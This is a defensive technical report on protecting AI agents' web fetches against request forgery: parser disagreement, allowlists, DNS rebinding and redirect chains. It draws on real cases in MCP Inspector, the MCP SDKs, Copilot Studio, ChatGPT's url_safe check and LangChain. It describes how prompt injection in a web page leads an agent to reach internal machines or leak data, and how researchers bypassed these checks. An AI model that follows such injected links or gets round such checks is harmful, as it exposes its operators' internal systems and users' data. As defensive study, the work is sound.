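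In January 2022 the security companies Claroty and Snyk reported major differences between many URL libraries, along with eight vulnerabilities that developers had since patched. Leitschuh (2023) opened a public discussion in WHATWG's URL project to collect every security flaw caused by such differences. Later that year Anne van Kesteren, who edits the WHATWG standard, wrote there that using different parsers is "a known security vulnerability" and one reason the standard exists. But van Kesteren (2023) ruled out changing the standard over the issue at hand, because that would break the web. The parsers are unlikely to converge soon, because browsers have to open the malformed addresses that already exist.

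### How developers check URLs in practice

Parser disagreement matters only if a developer checks the URL. In *SSRF vs. Developers*, Wessels, Koch and colleagues (2024) looked for such checks in PHP web applications. They downloaded 30,870 projects from GitHub, and their program successfully analysed 27,078. It traced each flow, a route by which a visitor's input could reach a function that makes web requests. The team then read the most suspicious code by hand.

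| Step | Number |
|---|---|
| Projects analysed | 27,078 |
| Projects with a suspicious flow | 1,040 |
| Flows in which the visitor's text begins the URL | 237 |
| Of those flows, the ones in real applications | 158 |
| Flows in real applications where an outsider could choose the host | 104 |

Only three flows, in two applications, had a defence that the team considered sound. Both applications used allowlists.

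Of the 237 flows, 158 were in real applications. Most of the others were in hacking tools, some of them deliberately insecure for training. Of the 158, 18 were false alarms and 36 did not let an outsider choose the host, which leaves 104. That figure is probably more useful than the description in the paper's abstract, which calls the great majority of the 237 vulnerable.

The team also found that 38 flows had no checks, 26 had some form of allowlist and 10 had a blocklist. Fourteen of the checks were broken. Five flows used a well-established URL parser, and only six checked the host. Regular expressions, patterns for matching text, were the most common method.

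One of the broken checks was in LibreX, a search engine that fetched pictures for its visitors from a short list of approved domains. The policy was right, but the developers wrote their own function to find the domain instead of using PHP's built-in parser. Their function cut the URL at slashes and dots without accounting for the other parts, so for some URLs it returned an approved domain although the request would go elsewhere. This let an outsider choose the scheme, host and port.

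Wessels and colleagues conclude that developers are still unaware of SSRF. Their survey of ready-made tools supports this, since only four of the 30,870 projects used one of the safer request libraries available. Other findings suggest that awareness would not have been enough. Several PHP functions that open local files also fetch URLs, so some developers may not have known that they had built a URL fetcher. WordPress's documentation said the output of one cleaning function was safe to use in web requests, but the function does nothing to prevent SSRF. The team found a plugin that relied on it.

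The team collected these projects in July 2023, before MCP existed, and other languages have different libraries, so the percentages are a poor guide to agents' tools. The kinds of mistake carry over better, as Claude Code and webpack show.

### Blocklists and allowlists

Some developers extract the host correctly but compare it with a list of forbidden names. Include Security's *Mitigating SSRF in 2023* (2023) shows a typical list with four entries, which cover the usual ways to refer to the machine itself and the address of the cloud metadata service. The company, which tests software for security flaws, calls this the worst approach. The list omits the stock database and every other internal machine. Software also accepts several notations for the same numerical address, and the list catches only the ones its author thought of. An outsider can also register a new domain that isn't on the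 list.

The two kinds of list also fail differently when somebody forgets an entry. If an allowlist lacks a supplier, the agent can't open that supplier's site and the employee complains. An internal machine missing from a blocklist causes no visible problem until somebody abuses the gap. Wessels and colleagues add that a blocklist depends on knowing where the software will run. A list that is adequate in an office may leave the metadata service exposed when the company moves the program to a cloud.

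OWASP's 2021 Top 10 recommended allowlists and told developers not to rely on blocklists or regular expressions. That's good advice for anyone who can write an allowlist, but it doesn't much help the developer of a link preview, which has to work for any site a user mentions.

OWASP's *Server-Side Request Forgery Prevention Cheat Sheet* deals with this by separating two cases. In the first, the application needs to contact only identified and trusted systems. The cheat sheet's example is a web application that takes a person's details and creates a profile in an internal personnel system. The developer knows which system that is, so an allowlist is practical. In the second, the application must be able to contact any external address. The security company Rapid7 (2021) makes a similar distinction.

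For an agent that browses the open web, as for link previews, the broker can usually restrict only the kind of destination. Nette's default policy, for example, accepts only HTTPS on port 443 at a public address. This is an allowlist for the scheme and port, but in effect a blocklist for the destination. It is much better than a blocklist of names because it refuses whole ranges of numerical addresses. The broker can apply this blocklist only after looking up the name.

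A coding agent that only installs packages, the ready-made pieces of code that programs build on, is closer to the personnel-system example. Packages usually come from a public registry or the company's own copy of one, so a handful of host names may be enough. The list tends to grow, though, because some packages download files from other hosts during installation, and a programmer may ask the same agent to read documentation. The operator can then give each activity its own list or allow the agent to reach the open web, which is easier but also removes the restriction on package installation.

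The price-comparison agent lies in between. An allowlist of the suppliers' domains covers most of its work, but not the price list on another company's servers. The broker can refuse that request or ask the employee to approve the new host. The broker should not let the model add the host, because the link may come from the same page as a hostile review. The allowlist limits the damage from prompt injection only if nothing the model reads can change the list.

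### Parse once and compare the whole name

The lasting fix is to use the same parsed URL for both the check and the connection. The broker parses the URL once and rejects it if the parts are unclear. It compares the entire host name with the list. It then passes the host, port and path as separate values to the component that connects, and discards the original text.

Using the same parser for the check and the connection works even if the parser has a bug. If it misreads a strange URL and finds the wrong host, the broker checks that host against the list and contacts it only if it is there. The agent then gets a useless page, but the request has still gone to an approved host. Two excellent parsers that disagree on one URL in a million are easier to exploit than one mediocre parser, because an attacker can use that URL to make the broker approve one host and contact another.

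Stenberg's advice in *Don't mix URL parsers* (daniel.haxx.se, 2022) follows the same reasoning. In 2018, largely in response to Tsai's talk, the curl project began offering its URL parser separately to programs that use libcurl, curl's library for making transfers. These programs can now split a URL exactly as libcurl will when it connects. The option was useful even though the parser had a bug in how it handled encoded characters in host names, which Claroty and Snyk found and Stenberg fixed.

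OWASP's *Top Ten Proactive Controls 2024* (2024) warns developers about Unicode, the system that assigns a number to every written character, and about other character conversions. Some software replaces an unusual character with a plain one. If that happens after the check, the broker will look up a different name from the one it approved, so all conversions should come before the comparison.

A drawback of strict parsing is that it rejects malformed links, which some working websites use. A browser maker would lose users by refusing these links, but a broker can be stricter because the agent can report the refusal or look for the page another way.

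The operator gets this benefit only if the broker makes the connection itself, because then only the broker's reading of the URL counts. If the broker merely approves the URL and the agent's tool fetches it, two programs again read the same text and can interpret it differently. Limiting which part of the URL an outsider controls is not a full substitute for having the broker connect. Wessels and colleagues note that characters in the outsider's portion can confuse a parser even when the developer has fixed the scheme and domain. Google's MCP Toolbox had a related weakness, where control of the path was enough to redirect a request.

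By now the broker has confirmed that the agent asked for prices.boxes.example and that the employee approved that name, but not which machine will answer. The domain's owner decides what numerical address the name leads to and can change it between the check and the connection. The approved site may also reply with a redirect to a host that isn't on the list. And a URL with an approved host can still carry the company's current prices in its path or query, which is why the OpenAI system described in a later section checks exact URLs and not only hosts.

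## DNS rebinding and the gap between check and connection

After a broker approves a host name, it looks the name up in DNS to get an IP address. In a DNS rebinding attack, the name's owner gives a public address when the broker checks the name and an internal one a moment later, when the broker connects. Researchers first developed the attack against web browsers, but it threatens any program that looks up a name once to check it and again to use it.

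### How a name becomes an address

Whoever registers a domain also chooses the name server that answers queries about it. A program that needs the address of prices.boxes.example usually queries a resolver, a service run by the company or its internet provider. The resolver queries the domain's name server and returns the answer. The answer may contain several addresses, so that a client can try another if the first doesn't respond. It may also contain an alias for a different name, which the resolver then looks up.

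Each answer carries a time to live (TTL), the number of seconds a resolver may keep and reuse it. A long TTL saves repeated lookups, but a short one lets the owner move a site to another machine quickly. The DNS standard of 1987 allows a TTL of zero, so that every lookup goes back to the owner's server.

The owner of a public DNS name can make it resolve to an internal address. *Protecting Browsers from DNS Rebinding Attacks* (Jackson, Barth and colleagues, 2009) points out that companies have good reasons to do this, since one name can lead employees to a private address and everyone else to a public one. An attacker can do the same with their own domain, without breaking into anyone's name server. DNSSEC, which adds signatures to DNS answers, doesn't prevent this, because the owner of a domain can validly sign any answer about it.

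### One request, two answers

In this version of the example, the broker lets the agent visit any public site. A review on a supplier's page links to a "price list" at lists.example, a domain the outsider owns. The broker looks up the name, confirms that the address is public, and hands the URL to an ordinary download library, which then looks up the name again.

| Time | Event | Address of lists.example |
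|---|---|---|
| 0.00 s | The broker looks up the name and receives an answer with a TTL of zero | 203.0.113.10 (standing in for a public address) |
| 0.02 s | The broker approves the URL | 203.0.113.10 |
| 0.03 s | The owner changes the answer | 10.0.0.12 (internal) |
| 0.05 s | The download library looks up the name | 10.0.0.12 |
| 0.06 s | The library connects to the company's stock database | 10.0.0.12 |

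Careful parsing doesn't prevent this, because both lookups use the same, correctly extracted name. An allowlist of names would stop the stranger who owns lists.example, but not the owner of an approved domain. In the price-comparison example, the suppliers own the approved domains and may have a motive to try it.

Programmers call the general fault "time of check to time of use". A program checks something, then relies on the result after the thing may have changed. In the textbook case, a program checks whether a user may write to a file, then opens the file by name after the user has swapped it for another. An attacker usually has to get the timing right to exploit such a gap. Rebinding depends less on timing because the attacker's own name server receives both lookups and can answer them differently, so shortening the gap between them doesn't fix the fault.

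### Java applets in 1996

The history begins with applets, small programs that a browser downloaded with a web page and ran on the user's machine. An applet was supposed to connect only to the server it came from. *Java Security* (Dean, Felten and Wallach, 1996) examined how Netscape's browser and Sun's Java software enforced this rule. The software looked up all the addresses of the host that had supplied the applet, then all the addresses of the host the applet was trying to contact. If any address appeared in both lists, it allowed the connection.

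The applet could name any host, so an attacker could make it name one in the attacker's domain, and the attacker's name server would then supply the second list. It could return two addresses, one for the machine that the applet came from and one for the intended victim. Because the lists then overlapped, the applet could connect to the victim. If the user's browser was behind a company firewall, the applet was too. Dean and colleagues demonstrated the attack with an applet that used an old flaw in a mail program to run commands on another machine.

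Sun and Netscape issued patches, but a separate flaw described in the same study reopened the hole. The CERT Coordination Center (1996), which publishes security warnings, told operators of web proxies that they could refuse to fetch any applets. Java's developers later changed the rule so that an applet could connect only to the numerical address it came from.

The Princeton attack used a single misleading DNS answer that contained both addresses. In 2001, researchers described the version in which the answer changes over time.

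### Browsers in 2007

The later attacks exploited the same-origin policy, the browser rule that generally stops one site's scripts from reading another site's pages. The browser distinguishes sites by scheme, host name and port, not IP address, so a script from lists.example can read whatever the browser fetches from lists.example. If that name now resolves to an internal machine, the script can read that machine's pages and send them to the attacker.

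Browser makers had responded with pinning, in which the browser keeps the first address for a fixed period regardless of the TTL. Internet Explorer 7 kept it for 30 minutes and Safari 3 for one second. In a study first published in 2007, Jackson and colleagues found that pinning no longer worked, as they could rebind a name in all the main browsers within about four seconds. Plug-ins such as Java and Flash made matters worse because they looked up names separately, so a browser and a plug-in could hold different addresses for the same name even if both pinned correctly.

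The team measured the danger by buying advertisements on three nights in April 2007, at $0.50 per thousand views. The advertisement used rebinding to fetch a file from a target machine in the team's own laboratory, without the user clicking on anything. It succeeded in 30,636 of 50,951 views, from 27,480 different IP addresses. About 54% of views therefore yielded a new address, so 100,000 addresses would cost roughly $93. An attacker could have sent spam or fake advertising clicks from those addresses for as long as the advertisement stayed open. The median time was 32 seconds, but a quarter of the connections lasted more than four minutes.

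These prices and success rates are for browsers and plug-ins that are long gone. The attack failed more often on Macs because their operating system kept DNS answers for a while even when the TTL was zero. This is still relevant to testing for rebinding, because a developer who tests a fetching tool on such a machine may conclude that the tool is safe when the cache has hidden the fault.

Jackson and colleagues proposed that plug-ins request permission from the destination before opening a direct connection, and Adobe, Sun and Microsoft adopted versions of this. For company networks, the researchers recommended a resolver that refuses to return internal addresses for outside names. They wrote one, dnswall, in 300 lines of code, and several open-source router projects added similar protection. This filtering requires identifying which addresses are internal, which is harder on networks that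 use publicly routable addresses behind the firewall.

The team also recommended that servers check the Host header, the line in a web request that gives the host name the client requested. After rebinding, the browser still sends the attacker's host name there, so a server configured with its own host name can reject the request. Home routers often aren't configured with theirs, so the team preferred the filter for them.

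With stricter pinning, a browser could have lost access to a site when one server failed. The team spent a day repeatedly looking up 336 host names that popular sites used, and 42% of them resolved to more than one address. For those names, a browser that pinned a single address would have had only 16.4% of the addresses available on average. A broker can avoid most of this problem because it needs to keep an address only until it has connected, while a browser has to hold its pin for as long as a page's scripts keep making requests.

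### From browsers to servers

The attack is simpler when a server does the fetching, because the attacker doesn't have to lure a user to a page or run a script in a browser. The attacker instead targets the developer's check that an address is public, and the server may perform the second lookup on its own a few milliseconds after the first. By 2021 the danger was familiar enough that OWASP mentioned it in its Top 10 advice on SSRF.

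As in the browser attacks, the attacker controls the domain name, but most of the browser defences work less well here. Pinning in a user's browser doesn't protect a server, and the Host check depends on every internal machine making it. The company's resolver can still filter answers, but the main fix has to go into the program that fetches the URL.

### Connecting to the checked address

The repair removes the second lookup:

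1. Look up the name once, and follow any alias to its final addresses.
2. Check every address in the answer, and refuse the request if any of them is internal.
3. Connect to one of the checked addresses by number.
4. Repeat the process for each new connection.

The second step covers every address because a client may try the next one if the first fails. Java's original check wrongly accepted a single match. The broker must also recognise internal addresses in both the older IPv4 format and the newer IPv6 format. Syed lists the ranges that MCP servers should block, including private networks, the machine's own addresses, and the "link-local" range that contains the usual cloud metadata address. An IPv6 address can contain an IPv4 address, so the broker should extract the embedded address before comparing it with these ranges. *Local Network Access Standard*, a master's thesis by van Ieperen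 (2026), describes a proposed browser standard that does the same.

A broker that connects by IP address still needs the hostname. The remote server needs the name in the Host header, because one machine may serve many sites. With HTTPS, the client also compares the name with the server's certificate, a signed document that shows which names the server may use. A developer who replaces the name in the URL with an IP address will often break that comparison and may be tempted to turn it off. The broker should pass the address and the name to its connection code as separate values.

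Unlike plain HTTP, HTTPS offers some protection against rebinding because the client checks the server's certificate. The stock database would not normally have a valid certificate for lists.example, so the client would disconnect before sending its request. It would already have opened a connection, though, so the outsider could still probe for internal machines.

The broker can safely send several requests over one open connection, because they all go to the machine it already checked. A retry or a redirect may need a new connection, which needs its own check. If the broker instead stores the result "lists.example is safe" and looks the name up again later, it reopens the gap between check and connection.

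Some client libraries let a developer inspect the address after the lookup and just before the connection. This works as well as looking up the name separately, provided that the library then connects to the inspected address. Syed therefore calls for checking the address at connection time rather than when the program parses the URL. A firewall can add a second layer of protection. It filters packets by destination IP address, so a DNS change doesn't bypass it, but it protects only the address ranges that someone has configured it to block.

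### When a proxy looks up the name

The agent's fetch tool can follow all these steps and still be vulnerable if the company sends its web traffic through a proxy, a server that makes requests on behalf of other programs. The tool gives the proxy a host name, and the proxy looks it up again. The proxy may then connect to a different address from the one the tool checked.

Jackson and colleagues found a version of this problem in Java. When a user's browser was behind a proxy, Java requested an applet by host name and the proxy looked up the address. If the applet later opened its own connection, Java looked up the name again, and the attacker could supply a different address. A related problem was that browsers behind proxies never received the remote server's real address. Others had made two proposals for proxies to include it in their replies, but neither had been adopted.

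The two lookups can return different addresses even without an attack. A proxy inside the company may use an internal resolver, which returns a private address for a name that has a public address elsewhere. A fetch tool with a different resolver would approve the public address, and the proxy would then connect to the private one.

The component that connects must therefore check the address itself, or at least receive an IP address that has already been checked and use it without resolving the name again. If the proxy resolves names, the rules belong in the proxy, even if the company calls some other component its broker. The operator also has to block any route that lets the agent's tools bypass the proxy and its checks.

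### An agent's fetch tool led inward

Rebinding can affect agents in two directions. In the price-comparison example, the agent sends a request that reaches an internal machine. The page-fetching MCP server in Syed's draft was vulnerable to this because, according to public reports, it passed URLs to its web client without checking the resolved address.

Tools that control a browser need more care. Such a tool may use the user's own profile, which is already logged in to various sites, so a forged request can reach private accounts as well as internal machines. Pages also load images and run scripts, which produces many requests that the model did not initiate, so all of the browser's traffic has to go through the broker.

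### A web page that reaches a local MCP server

A request can also go in the other direction, from a web page in the user's own browser to an MCP server on the same computer. Many MCP servers run locally because they work with the user's files or programs. Some communicate with the agent's software through standard input and output ("stdio"), which web pages can't access. Others accept web requests at localhost, the name a computer uses for itself. Developers often don't require a password for these servers because they assume that only the user's own programs can connect.

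The browser is one of those programs. If a user visits a malicious page, the page's owner can rebind its host name to the user's own machine. The page's script can then call the MCP server's tools as if it were the agent. A broker for the agent's traffic would not receive the request, because it doesn't pass through the agent or leave the computer.

This had happened to local software before MCP. Van Ieperen recounts that Tavis Ormandy, a security researcher, found in 2017 that web pages could use rebinding to control Transmission, a file-sharing program that runs in the background. One of its settings ran a command whenever a download finished, so an attacker could take over the machine.

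The most serious MCP case of 2025 involved MCP Inspector, Anthropic's tool for testing and debugging MCP servers. It has a web interface and a separate component that can run programs, because it starts MCP servers on request. GitLab's advisory of 13 June, *CVE-2025-49596* (2025), explains that this component didn't verify that requests came from the interface. *Critical RCE Vulnerability in Anthropic MCP Inspector* (Lumelsky, 2025) reports that a malicious web page could therefore run any command on a developer's computer. The flaw's severity was 9.4 out of 10.

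Lumelsky's company, Oligo Security, reported the flaw on 18 April 2025 and learned that another researcher had reported it on 26 March. The attack also worked without rebinding, through a long-standing weakness in how browsers handle one special address, so a defence against rebinding alone would have left the Inspector exposed. The fix required each request to include a secret session token and added checks on the Host header and the Origin header, which identifies the site whose page made the request.

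In December 2025 the same weakness turned up in the official software development kits (SDKs) for building MCP servers. GitLab's *CVE-2025-66414* (2025) covers the TypeScript SDK, and GitLab's *CVE-2025-66416* (2025) covers the Python SDK. Both SDKs included protection against rebinding, but it was off by default.

| Software | Affected versions | Default after the fix |
|---|---|---|
| MCP Inspector | Below 0.14.1 | Requires a session token and checks the Host and Origin headers |
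| TypeScript SDK | Below 1.24.0 | Turns on protection for localhost servers built with the kit's createMcpExpressApp function |
| Python SDK | Below 1.23.0 | Turns on protection for localhost servers built with the kit's FastMCP class |

The SDK flaws affected only servers that accepted web requests on localhost without authentication, which MCP's guidance advises against. Both advisories still rate the severity 8.1. NVD's *CVE-2025-66414 Detail* gives the TypeScript flaw 7.6 on a newer version of the scale. Updating the SDK doesn't fix every server, because developers who built theirs from lower-level parts still have to add the check.

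The other official SDKs had the same gap. The Java SDK didn't check the Origin header before version 1.0.0, according to an advisory reproduced by Mondoo, a security company. NVD's *CVE-2026-34742 Detail* records the fault in the Go SDK before 1.4.0. According to Mondoo, the Rust SDK's developers fixed theirs in April 2026 by accepting only names for the local machine. Rapid7 lists the Ruby SDK as vulnerable before 0.23.0.

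The Java advisory quotes the MCP specification's rule that servers must validate the Origin header on all connections to prevent rebinding. Syed's statement that the specification sets no binding security requirements is therefore too broad. Even so, six official kits either omitted the check or left it off by default. Turning it on by default does more than the rule to protect users of software whose developers never read the specification, though it can break existing installations. Google chose to avoid that risk when it added a host check to its own MCP server. Rapid7 notes that the server still accepts every host by default and prints a warning.

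A header check also has to compare the whole host name. Van Ieperen describes ASUS driver software that accepted any origin containing the company's host name. Claude Code's list of trusted sites had much the same mistake.

The Model Context Protocol project's current documentation shows that the Inspector has become stricter. It listens only on the local machine by default, and no setting turns off its origin check. Users must change a setting whose name begins with "DANGEROUSLY" to make it listen on every network interface. The ready-made container image changes that setting because it would otherwise be unreachable, so the documentation's advice is to expose the container's ports only to the user's own machine.

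Browser makers have begun to close this route. Chrome (2025) announced a permission prompt for websites that try to contact a user's local network, and *Intent to Extend Experiment* (Chromestatus) reports that version 142 introduced the restriction. van Ieperen finds that such prompts effectively mitigate traditional rebinding, but worries that people will learn to accept them without reading. van Ieperen also crawled 45,000 websites and found many that contacted local addresses, mostly to detect bots, to reach an installed program or because of a developer's mistake. When an agent controls the browser, the operator can deny this permission in advance, so the decision doesn't depend on what the model has just read on the page.

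## Redirects from an approved site to an unapproved one

A broker that connects only to the address it has checked can still be redirected to another one. In a redirect, the server replies with a status code in the 300s and the URL the client should request instead. Code 301, for example, means that the page has moved permanently. Unlike DNS rebinding, which changes the machine behind a name without any visible sign, a redirect includes the new URL in the reply, where the broker could read it. Many programs never check this URL because the library that makes their requests follows redirects automatically.

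### Why programs follow redirects unasked

*Exploitable Redirects on the Web* (Shue, Kalafut and Gupta) gives several ordinary reasons for redirects. A site moves a page and forwards visitors to the new location. A company registers misspellings of its name and forwards them to the real site. Many sites also route outgoing links through their own server to count clicks. *Not Here, Go There* (Garg, Alam and colleagues, 2025), a study of 11 million redirecting addresses, describes redirects as integral to the web.

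A developer who requests a page usually wants the page, not a notice that it has moved, so JavaScript's fetch function and Requests, a popular Python library, follow redirects by default. As a result, a program can contact a host whose URL its own code never handled.

Suppose the price-comparison agent asks for a page at prices.boxes.example. The broker finds the host on its allowlist, confirms that its address is public, and passes the request to a download library. The supplier's server redirects the library to a marketing firm that counts clicks, and the firm's server redirects it to the company's internal stock database. The library makes three requests and returns the last page. The broker has checked only the first URL, and its log may not contain the other two.

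Checking only the first and last addresses is not enough, because following a redirect sends a request to each address along the way. An internal service might carry out a change when it receives the request, then redirect the client to a harmless public page. The broker has to check each address before contacting it.

Webpack's feature for downloading code during a build checked the first URL against its list of permitted addresses but didn't check the redirects that followed. This fault was separate from its faulty text comparison.

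### Open redirects on trusted sites

In the example, the supplier or its marketing company would have to set up the harmful redirect. With an open redirect, an outsider can use a legitimate site to do the same thing. Some sites put the destination of a forwarding link in a URL parameter, and their servers forward visitors to whatever address the parameter contains. Anyone can then write a link to the trusted site that sends visitors to a different one. Criminals have used such links in phishing emails, where the reader sees a familiar name at the start of the URL.

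Shue and colleagues measured how many of these links were open. They crawled about 2.5 million pages, starting partly from an October 2007 version of a web directory, and found 557,646 redirecting links with a URL among their parameters. They could test 161,142 of these by replacing the destination with a page of their own. In 128,058 cases, or 79%, the server redirected them to that page. Another 2,346 links had some protection, but simple changes to the link bypassed it.

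The 79% is a share of one kind of link, not of websites, and it is too old to describe the web today. The study also found that popular sites had the highest share of open redirects, which is more worrying for anyone who writes an allowlist because those are the sites an operator is most likely to trust.

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) gives redirects as one reason a list of trusted sites isn't enough to protect an agent's user. If a system checks only the first domain, an attacker can sometimes send traffic through a trusted site to a server the attacker controls.

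### Copilot Studio and Microsoft's internal services

Microsoft's Copilot Studio lets customers build chat assistants and choose phrases that trigger actions. One available action sends a web request from Microsoft's servers. On 21 June 2024, Tenable told Microsoft that these requests could reach internal services.

The action had a check that refused direct requests to the cloud's metadata service. According to Tenable's *SSRFing the Web with the Help of Copilot Studio*, it also refused a domain name that resolved to that service, so it apparently did more than compare the text of the address. Tenable then directed the action to its own public server. The check accepted that server's address, the server replied with a redirect to the metadata service, and Microsoft's system followed it. Tenable used a second weakness to get past a further defence in the metadata service.

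The reply appeared in the assistant's chat, so this was not blind SSRF. Tenable obtained temporary credentials and used them to get the keys to an internal database. The database's firewall blocked outside connections but accepted those from Microsoft's own infrastructure, including Copilot Studio. Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio SSRF* (2024) reports what appeared to be read and write access to the database. The researchers could also contact other machines on the same local network.

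Customers shared this infrastructure. Tenable tested the flaw from several customer accounts and found no other customer's data immediately accessible, but warned that any damage to the infrastructure could affect many customers. The attacker needed only an account that could build an assistant, and did not use prompt injection because they could write the request directly.

Microsoft confirmed the behaviour within five days. Tenable reported a possible bypass on 2 July, and Microsoft was still rolling out fixes on 23 July. On 6 August, Microsoft said it had fully mitigated the flaw, CVE-2024-38206, which has a severity score of 8.5, according to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Vulnerability Led to Information Disclosure*. Customers did not have to do anything. Tenable's advisory doesn't describe what Microsoft changed, so we can learn more from this case about the flaw than about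 how to fix it.

Tenable had recently used the same kind of redirect against three other Microsoft products: Azure AI Studio, Azure ML Studio and Azure Health Bot. Microsoft patched the flaws in AI Studio and ML Studio before Tenable could report them, but evidently didn't make the same repair everywhere. A single shared check would have prevented this inconsistency, as it would have with JPMorgan's two tools.

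### ChatGPT and Bing's result links

ChatGPT's answers can include links and images. Images are riskier because the user's browser may load them without a click, and loading an image sends its full URL to the image's server. If an attacker gets the model to put private data in that URL, the server's owner can read it.

OpenAI added a check called url_safe in December 2023, according to *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on security researcher Johann Rehberger's blog, Embrace The Red. ChatGPT sent the URLs of most links and images to OpenAI's servers before displaying them, and left out those the servers judged unsafe. OpenAI didn't publish the rules at the time. Tenable's *HackedGPT* (2025) concludes from experiments that the rules depended on the domain, the URL's parameters and the conversation, among other things.

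Tenable also found that url_safe accepted every URL at bing.com. Links in Bing's search results go first to bing.com, which then forwards the user to the listed site. Every site in Bing's index therefore had a link that would pass the check. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT url_safe Mechanism Bypass* calls this "essentially an open redirect as a service". An outsider only had to get a page indexed to obtain such a link.

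Shue and colleagues' study excluded links like Bing's from its definition of open redirects because nobody could change where an existing link led. But a fixed link is enough for an attacker who can obtain one that leads to their own site. Attackers couldn't add private data to the URL of a fixed link, which limited what they could do, but Tenable still sent out small pieces of data by using several links.

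In Copilot Studio, an untrusted server redirected the request to Microsoft's internal services, and the attacker wanted the reply. In ChatGPT, a trusted site redirected the request to an untrusted server, and the request itself leaked the data. Blocking internal addresses would have stopped only the first attack, because every address in the second was public.

The fixes have to differ too. Microsoft's system followed the redirect itself, so it could have checked the new address before continuing. OpenAI's servers approved a URL and left the user's browser to load it, so the check was over before the browser received the redirect. To check each address in the chain, OpenAI would have to fetch the image itself or follow the link before approving it. It could also stop treating bing.com as safe.

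It isn't clear when OpenAI closed the Bing route. Tenable reported it on 10 December 2024, asked for an update six times by early March, and published its advisory before there was a fix. On 11 July 2025, in correspondence about a related flaw, OpenAI told Tenable that it had improved the check, according to Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* (2025). That change was apparently not enough, because Tenable's November report includes two demonstrations on ChatGPT 5, released in August, that relied on the url_safe bypass.

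Rehberger dates a stronger version of url_safe to around August 2025. In January 2026 OpenAI explained that it checked whether the exact URL was already public and no longer relied on the site's reputation. A later section examines this approach. OpenAI didn't mention Bing's links in its explanation. Rehberger considers the new check a significant improvement but not a complete solution.

Bing caused a similar problem for Microsoft in 2026, although without a redirect. SC Media's *SearchLeak vulnerability allows data theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise* describes an attack in which Bing itself fetched the attacker's URL, bypassing the browser's restrictions on where a page could send requests. An operator who allows a domain therefore also allows any requests that domain will forward or make for strangers.

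### LangChain's repairs in 2026

LangChain is a framework for building applications around language models, with versions in Python and JavaScript. Five advisories from early 2026 describe SSRF vulnerabilities in three of its components.

| Date | Component | Fault | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 February | Python function that estimates the cost of processing an image | Fetched any image URL without a check | Checked the URL before fetching |
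| 11 February | JavaScript web crawler | Compared only the start of each URL and did not block internal addresses | Compared the scheme, host and port, and blocked internal addresses |
| 25 February | The same crawler | Checked the first URL but not redirects | Checked every redirect and limited their number |
| 16 April | Python function that downloads a web page and splits it into sections | Checked the first URL but not redirects | Checked the address for every request, including redirects |
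| 16 April | The Python image function | Looked up the host name again after the check | Connected to the checked address and refused redirects |

The crawler follows links, so anyone who can put a link on a page it visits can influence where it goes next. GitHub's *CVE-2026-26019* gives forums as an example, and a customer's review on a supplier's page would work too. The first fix added a sound URL comparison and a check for internal addresses, but the crawler still used JavaScript's fetch function, which follows redirects by default. The crawler could therefore check a public URL and then follow its redirect to an internal machine. GitHub's *GHSA-mphv-75cg-56wg* (2026), published two weeks after the first advisory, calls this a "check-then-act" gap.

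The Python image function had a different second fault. In February, GitLab's *CVE-2026-26013* (2026) recorded that the function fetched URLs without validating them. LangChain added a check, but the check and the download looked up the host name separately, which left the function open to DNS rebinding. GitHub's *GHSA-R7W7-9XR2-QQ2R* (2026) covers the repair in April. The same evening, GitHub's *GHSA-fv5p-p927-qmxr* (2026) reported the unchecked redirects in the function that splits web pages.

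LangChain dealt with a missing check first, then redirects, then rebinding, though no single component went through all three stages. This history shows that adding a check can leave the next fault in place, but not that developers always discover the faults in this order. Both Python functions called the same checking code and then made the request separately, which allowed the redirect in one function and the rebinding in the other.

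In April, LangChain gave both functions a shared component that checks the address as part of making the connection. The JavaScript advisory describes a check before each redirect but doesn't mention tying the connection to the checked address. The Python repair added that protection seven weeks later.

The redirect fault in the page-splitting function is rated 6.5 for severity, and the rebinding fault in the image function is rated 3.1. The page-splitting function returned the page to the application, which might show it to an outsider. The image function used the reply only to measure the picture, so an outsider could learn little beyond whether an internal machine seemed to respond.

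LangChain also advised developers to stop using the page-splitting function to download pages, and instead to fetch the pages themselves and pass the text to LangChain. This gives the library one less way to make requests, but it moves the problem to each developer's own code, which may have no check at all.

### Refusing redirects

The simplest fix is to refuse every redirect. This suits a narrow task such as measuring an image, where a failed download matters little. The developer doesn't have to write code to check the new address, so there is no risk that a mistake in it lets a request through.

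However, refusing redirects would block many legitimate pages for an agent that reads the web. For example, publishers give each academic article a permanent identifier called a DOI. A DOI link redirects the reader to the article's current location, so an agent that couldn't follow redirects would be nearly useless for finding articles by DOI. *On the Persistence of Persistent Identifiers of the Scholarly Web* (2020) measured these redirect chains and found that, in one collection of DOIs, most requests produced chains of two, three or four links, whereas ordinary web addresses mostly produced one or two.

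An operator who has listed a few stable pages could still refuse redirects and update the list when a page moves. The price-comparison agent would be harder to run this way, because suppliers reorganise their sites and the employee would have to find each new address by hand.

### Checking every redirect

The broker can instead treat each redirect as a new request:

1. Turn off automatic redirects in the library that makes the connection.
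2. Read the new URL from the reply. If it is only a path, combine it with the current URL.
3. Repeat the full check, including the allowlist and the DNS lookup, and connect to the checked address.
4. Decide again which credentials, if any, the new host should receive.
5. Stop after a fixed number of redirects, so that two pages that point to each other can't keep the broker busy forever.

Because of the fourth step, the broker sends the supplier's password only to the supplier's own host, even if the site redirects the broker to another host on the allowlist.

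If a broker follows the whole chain in advance, approves the final URL and then lets the library fetch the original one, the server can answer the second request differently. This can happen even without an attacker. The DOI study found that the length of a chain varied with the type of HTTP request, so a broker that tests a link by requesting only its headers may see a different chain from the one a normal download follows.

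Checking each redirect takes more code than accepting the library's default, and it helps only if the broker has a useful rule to apply. With an allowlist, the broker can stop redirects to internal hosts and to unapproved external ones, but it will also block legitimate pages that have moved to a new host. If the agent may visit any public site, the broker will catch a redirect to the stock database but allow one to a stranger's server.

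Shue and colleagues describe pages that redirect visitors through an instruction in their HTML or a script, without using a redirect status code. A simple download tool returns such a page, but a browser follows the redirect and makes another request. This is another reason to send all of the browser's traffic through the broker.

### Returning the new address to the agent

A third option is for the broker to stop at the redirect and tell the agent where it leads. To continue, the agent makes a new tool call with the new URL, which the broker checks from the beginning. The model can first consider whether the destination makes sense for the task, and the log shows each address as a separate request.

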